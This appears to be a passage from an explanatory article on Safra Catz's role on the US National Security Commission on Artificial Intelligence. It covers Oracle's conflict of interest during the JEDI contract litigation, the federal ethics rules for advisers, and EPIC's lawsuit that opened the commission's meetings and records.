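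Catz's longest published remarks are from July 13, 2021, when she moderated a panel at the commission's Global Emerging Technology Summit. The panel included Mircea Geoană, NATO's deputy secretary general, and officials from the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. NATO published the transcript as Geoană's *Remarks* (2021). Catz often spoke for the commission during the panel. She said it had been bold enough to recommend a technology partnership with countries across both the Atlantic and the Pacific, and she told the panelists that "we agree" with their work.

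Catz spoke more personally after Geoană described living in communist Romania. She said that her father had also lived under communism and "escaped to freedom." People who cherish freedom "see these new technologies sometimes taking freedoms away," she said, which was why they felt such urgency. Later she warned that free peoples could lose their freedom if they did not organize together. These remarks are the best evidence of why the subject mattered to her, because they connect the competition with authoritarian countries to her family's history. They do not show whether she thought a steering committee or a new technology chief was the right answer.

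## Conflict of interest and secrecy

While Catz chaired the group on military and intelligence use of AI, Oracle, the company she ran, was suing the government over a Pentagon cloud contract. She was studying how the government should buy and adopt AI, which needs a great deal of computing power and data storage, and Oracle sold both. The commission also did this work in private until a court intervened.

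### Conflict, bias and misconduct

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could affect how they do an official job. The conflict comes with the position, so it exists even if the person behaves perfectly. Bias is a leaning in someone's judgment, and it need not involve money. A general who has spent 30 years with tanks may overrate them without owning shares in a company that makes them. Misconduct means breaking a rule, for example by helping to award a contract when the law required the person to stay out of the decision.

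Catz plainly had a conflict of interest, because Oracle could expect some of the business if the commission persuaded the Pentagon to move to commercial cloud services faster. It is much harder to tell whether this biased her, because an executive who sincerely believed the government bought technology too slowly would give the same advice as one who was thinking about sales. There is no public evidence that Catz broke a rule as a commissioner.

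### The JEDI contract

Under the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, one company would have supplied cloud computing to much of the Defense Department, including for classified work. Oracle objected to the plan to choose a single company and filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office, which rejected it in November 2018, the month Nunes appointed Catz. Oracle then sued in the US Court of Federal Claims.

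Oracle argued that the law required the Pentagon to divide the work among several companies, and that the minimum requirements unfairly shut out most bidders. It also accused several people who had worked on the contract at the Pentagon of having ties to Amazon. Amazon Web Services, which Jassy ran, was the favorite to win and joined the case on the government's side. When Catz and Jassy joined the commission, Inside Defense noted that their companies were opponents in court. The two ended up in the same working group.

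In April 2019 the Pentagon eliminated Oracle and IBM from the competition, leaving Amazon and Microsoft. Judge Eric Bruggink ruled against Oracle on July 12, the day after the commission's July plenary. He found one of the minimum requirements lawful, and Oracle could not meet it, so Oracle would not have won the contract even without the other flaws it alleged. He also accepted the Pentagon's finding that the conflicts of interest had not tainted the competition. An appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2020, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2021.

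Amazon did not get the JEDI contract either. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019, and Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the decision. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, while the lawsuit was still pending. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for work under a replacement worth up to $9 billion.

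People from all four companies had served on the commission. This shows how much business the commissioners' employers had at stake. It is not evidence of favoritism, because the companies were the obvious candidates for the work and the commission did not choose contractors.

In its own lawsuit, Oracle pointed to real ties between Pentagon staff and Amazon, but the court also asked whether those ties had affected the competition. By the same standard, Catz's position at Oracle is a good reason to examine her group's advice closely, but it does not show that the advice was slanted.

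### Jassy and the June 2019 meeting

Catz's emails include a routine scheduling exchange that probably matters less than the rivalry makes it seem. On May 20, 2019, the staff confirmed that the working group would next meet on June 11. Nine days later, one of Jassy's aides at Amazon wrote that Jassy could not make that date. The aide called the meetings "a very high priority for Andy" and offered June 3 or June 5 by video, or June 13 in person.

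Catz replied the same afternoon that the first two dates, both in the following week, were "a non-starter" for her. On June 13 she had a meeting of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives whose board she was on. She added, "Seems kind of late to move this now."

The next day she asked Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, whether June 11 was still the date. He was still working on it and asked for the rest of the day. "OK, just curious," she answered. That afternoon he told her that the date was fixed and that Jassy could not come, and the group met without Jassy.

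Neither Catz nor Bajraktari mentioned JEDI or the lawsuit in this exchange. Catz's reasons were ordinary, and the staff had another reason to keep the date, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was hosting the group that day. Her objection must have mattered somewhat, because she was the chair and rejected all three dates. But Bajraktari kept looking for a solution after she objected, which suggests that she did not decide the matter alone.

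### Do industry members skew the advice?

Critics of such appointments worry more about advice that favors the whole industry than about advice that favors one company over another. Taipei Times (2023) carried an investigation by the Guardian and Responsible Statecraft into a separate congressional commission on nuclear strategy. It found that nine of the commission's 12 members had financial ties to contractors that could benefit from its recommendations, or worked at think tanks with considerable funding from weapons makers. Such a commission may lean toward buying more weapons even if it never discusses a particular contract.

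The argument fits Catz's group fairly well. The group and the commission wanted the Pentagon to buy AI faster and improve its computing systems, and Oracle and Amazon could both profit if it did. Their rivalry gave each company a reason to resist advice that favored the other, but not advice that the government should spend more on cloud computing.

EPIC has criticized the government for putting money into untested AI instead of building up oversight and civil rights enforcement. It also faulted the commission's final report for proposing no substantive limits on AI for Congress to enact. EPIC acknowledged that the report recommended safeguards, including risk assessments and an independent auditor for AI systems. These would slow some purchases, so the commission did recommend some restraint in government buying.

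The main reply to the critics is that Congress wanted people who knew the industry. Someone who has run a large technology company knows things that officials may not about investment and public-private partnerships, which were both part of the commission's brief. The commissioners also had varied backgrounds, and Catz's group could not make a recommendation without a vote of the whole commission.

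The vote is a limited safeguard, since nearly half the members came from the technology industry. Their varied backgrounds are a better one, particularly on procurement, which McFarland knew from inside the Pentagon. The group had also heard from serving officers and officials, most of whom had no cloud services to sell, although they may have wanted bigger budgets. The conclusion that the Pentagon bought software too slowly therefore does not depend on trusting Catz or Jassy.

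The choice of subjects is more worrying. People who sell technology may be quicker to notice slow government purchasing than to ask whether the government needs the product. The group's September summary discusses obstacles to adoption at length but gives only a vague standard for safety. Industry bias could explain this emphasis, but so could the group's assigned subject, which was how to apply AI.

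### Ethics rules and disclosure

Outside experts who advise the government for a limited number of days usually serve as "special government employees." They count as government employees under the conflict-of-interest laws, according to the Department of Defense's *Ethics Guide for SGEs* (2024). The commissioners were very probably special government employees, because they were federal employees who served only occasionally and kept their regular jobs.

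The central rule is section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law. According to *DOC Ethics FACA Training* (2026), which the Department of Commerce wrote for members of its advisory committees, advisers may not take part in a "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on their financial interests, unless they have a written waiver or qualify for an exemption. A company's interests count as the adviser's own if he or she is its officer, director or employee. Owning more than $15,000 of a company's stock also creates a conflict, according to the Department of Defense's *Cautionary Guidance and Disqualification SGE* (2025).

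Both departments wrote these guides for their own advisers after the commission had closed. But the law itself is decades old and covers the whole executive branch, where Congress had placed the commission, so Oracle's interests legally counted as Catz's.

A "particular matter" is a decision that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a clearly defined group of them. The term excludes broad policy that affects a large and varied range of people. Catz would have had to stay out of any advice to split the JEDI contract among several companies, because that would have been a particular matter. Advice that the armed forces should adopt AI faster would almost certainly be too broad to count. Most of her group's conclusions were similarly broad, so she could probably work on them lawfully despite her conflict.

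Advice about the cloud industry alone would fall somewhere in between. Federal regulations let members of advisory committees work on matters that affect their employer's whole industry, as long as those matters don't affect the employer differently from its competitors. This exemption does not cover conflicts from owning the employer's stock, and Catz held Oracle stock worth far more than $15,000. It also applies only to committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), and until June 2020 the government denied that the commission was one.

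Officials check for conflicts of interest by having advisers list their jobs, investments and other interests. Many advisers use a confidential form. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure Report* (2020) states that the information will not be released to anyone who requests it unless the law allows. It is unclear whether the commissioners filed this form or another one.

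EPIC asked for every commissioner's financial and ethics disclosures. No disclosure form or recusal by Catz appears to be public. In November 2020, the commission withheld 17 records in full, totaling 155 pages, according to its letter to EPIC. Schmidt's disclosure was among the documents it withheld. That disclosure was 38 pages long, while such forms usually have a dozen pages at most, EPIC (2021) reported.

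Catz may have filed a complete form and stepped aside where necessary without the public learning of it. She made no public statement like Horvitz's about staying out of the private-sector recommendations, but her group worked in closed meetings in 2019, so outsiders could easily have missed a recusal.

Schmidt's case shows the limits of these rules. Javers (2022), in *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington*, reported for CNBC that Schmidt invested in AI startups while he led the commission and did not publicly disclose it. An ethics expert criticized the investments, and the reply on Schmidt's behalf was that he had followed all the rules. Both can be right, because an adviser can disclose everything to the government's ethics officials and still leave the public unable to judge the advice.

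### EPIC's lawsuit

In February 2019, EPIC asked the Pentagon for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. The Pentagon refused to expedite the request. EPIC sent a similar request to the commission itself on September 11 and sued both on September 27. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings, all closed, and had not published an agenda or minutes for any of them. In October, Judge Trevor McFadden declined to order the immediate release of records because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

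The first dispute was over whether the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request existing records from federal agencies. The government argued that the commission was not an agency because it only gave advice and had no substantial authority of its own. It also argued that applying FOIA to the commission would raise separation-of-powers problems between Congress and the President.

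On December 3, 2019, the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the argument that the commission was exempt from FOIA because it lacked independent authority. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch," and Congress had used those words for the commission. The test of independent authority came from cases about the President's own staff, and the commission was not in the White House. In the same defense act, Congress had also created a commission on cybersecurity and expressly exempted it from FOIA, but it did not exempt the AI commission.

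The commission released its first 105 pages in January 2020. A release in April gave the public its first look at the working groups' closed meetings.

The second dispute was over FACA, which requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their records available without waiting for a request. After the court ruled against it by calling the commission an agency, the government argued that the commission could not also be an advisory committee. It added that FACA exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees, and claimed that the commissioners were permanent part-timers.

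Judge McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for EPIC again on June 1, 2020. He explained that federal law has two definitions of an agency. The older one requires real power, such as the authority to make binding decisions, and the commission had none. It was an agency only under FOIA's broader definition, and an agency of that kind could also be an advisory committee. He also found that the commissioners were not permanent employees, because the commission was temporary, and that their irregular schedule made them "intermittent" rather than part-time.

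The government also warned that the two laws would conflict because, for example, FOIA lets agencies withhold internal deliberations that FACA is supposed to make public. McFadden answered that FACA already incorporates FOIA's exemptions, and that a body could release old records on request while publishing new ones as it produced them.

The judge ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records. Seven weeks later it held its first public plenary. The ruling came late for Catz's group, which had made its main findings in September 2019. Even an earlier ruling would not have opened everything, because FACA allows committees to close meetings that deal with classified information, as all five briefings at the group's first meeting did. But the public would have had notice of that meeting and might have been able to attend some of the later discussions.

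The commission made 14 releases, the last in February 2021. The two sides filed to end the case on July 6, 2021, and the court dismissed it the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). EPIC (2021) announced that the settlement resolved its claim for legal fees. By then the commission had approved its final report.

### The President's science council

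In March 2026, President Trump appointed Catz to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. She had stepped down as Oracle's chief executive the previous September and become executive vice chair of its board. Critics objected to the large number of technology executives on the council, much as they had to industry members on earlier commissions.

Catz's new position at Oracle does not remove the conflict, because the law treats a director's company the same way as a chief executive's. The case for appointing her is much the same as in 2018, because she knows how a large technology company works and the council can only advise. The council operates under FACA, so nobody should have to sue to establish that its meetings are normally public, as happened with the AI commission, but its members' financial disclosures may still be confidential.
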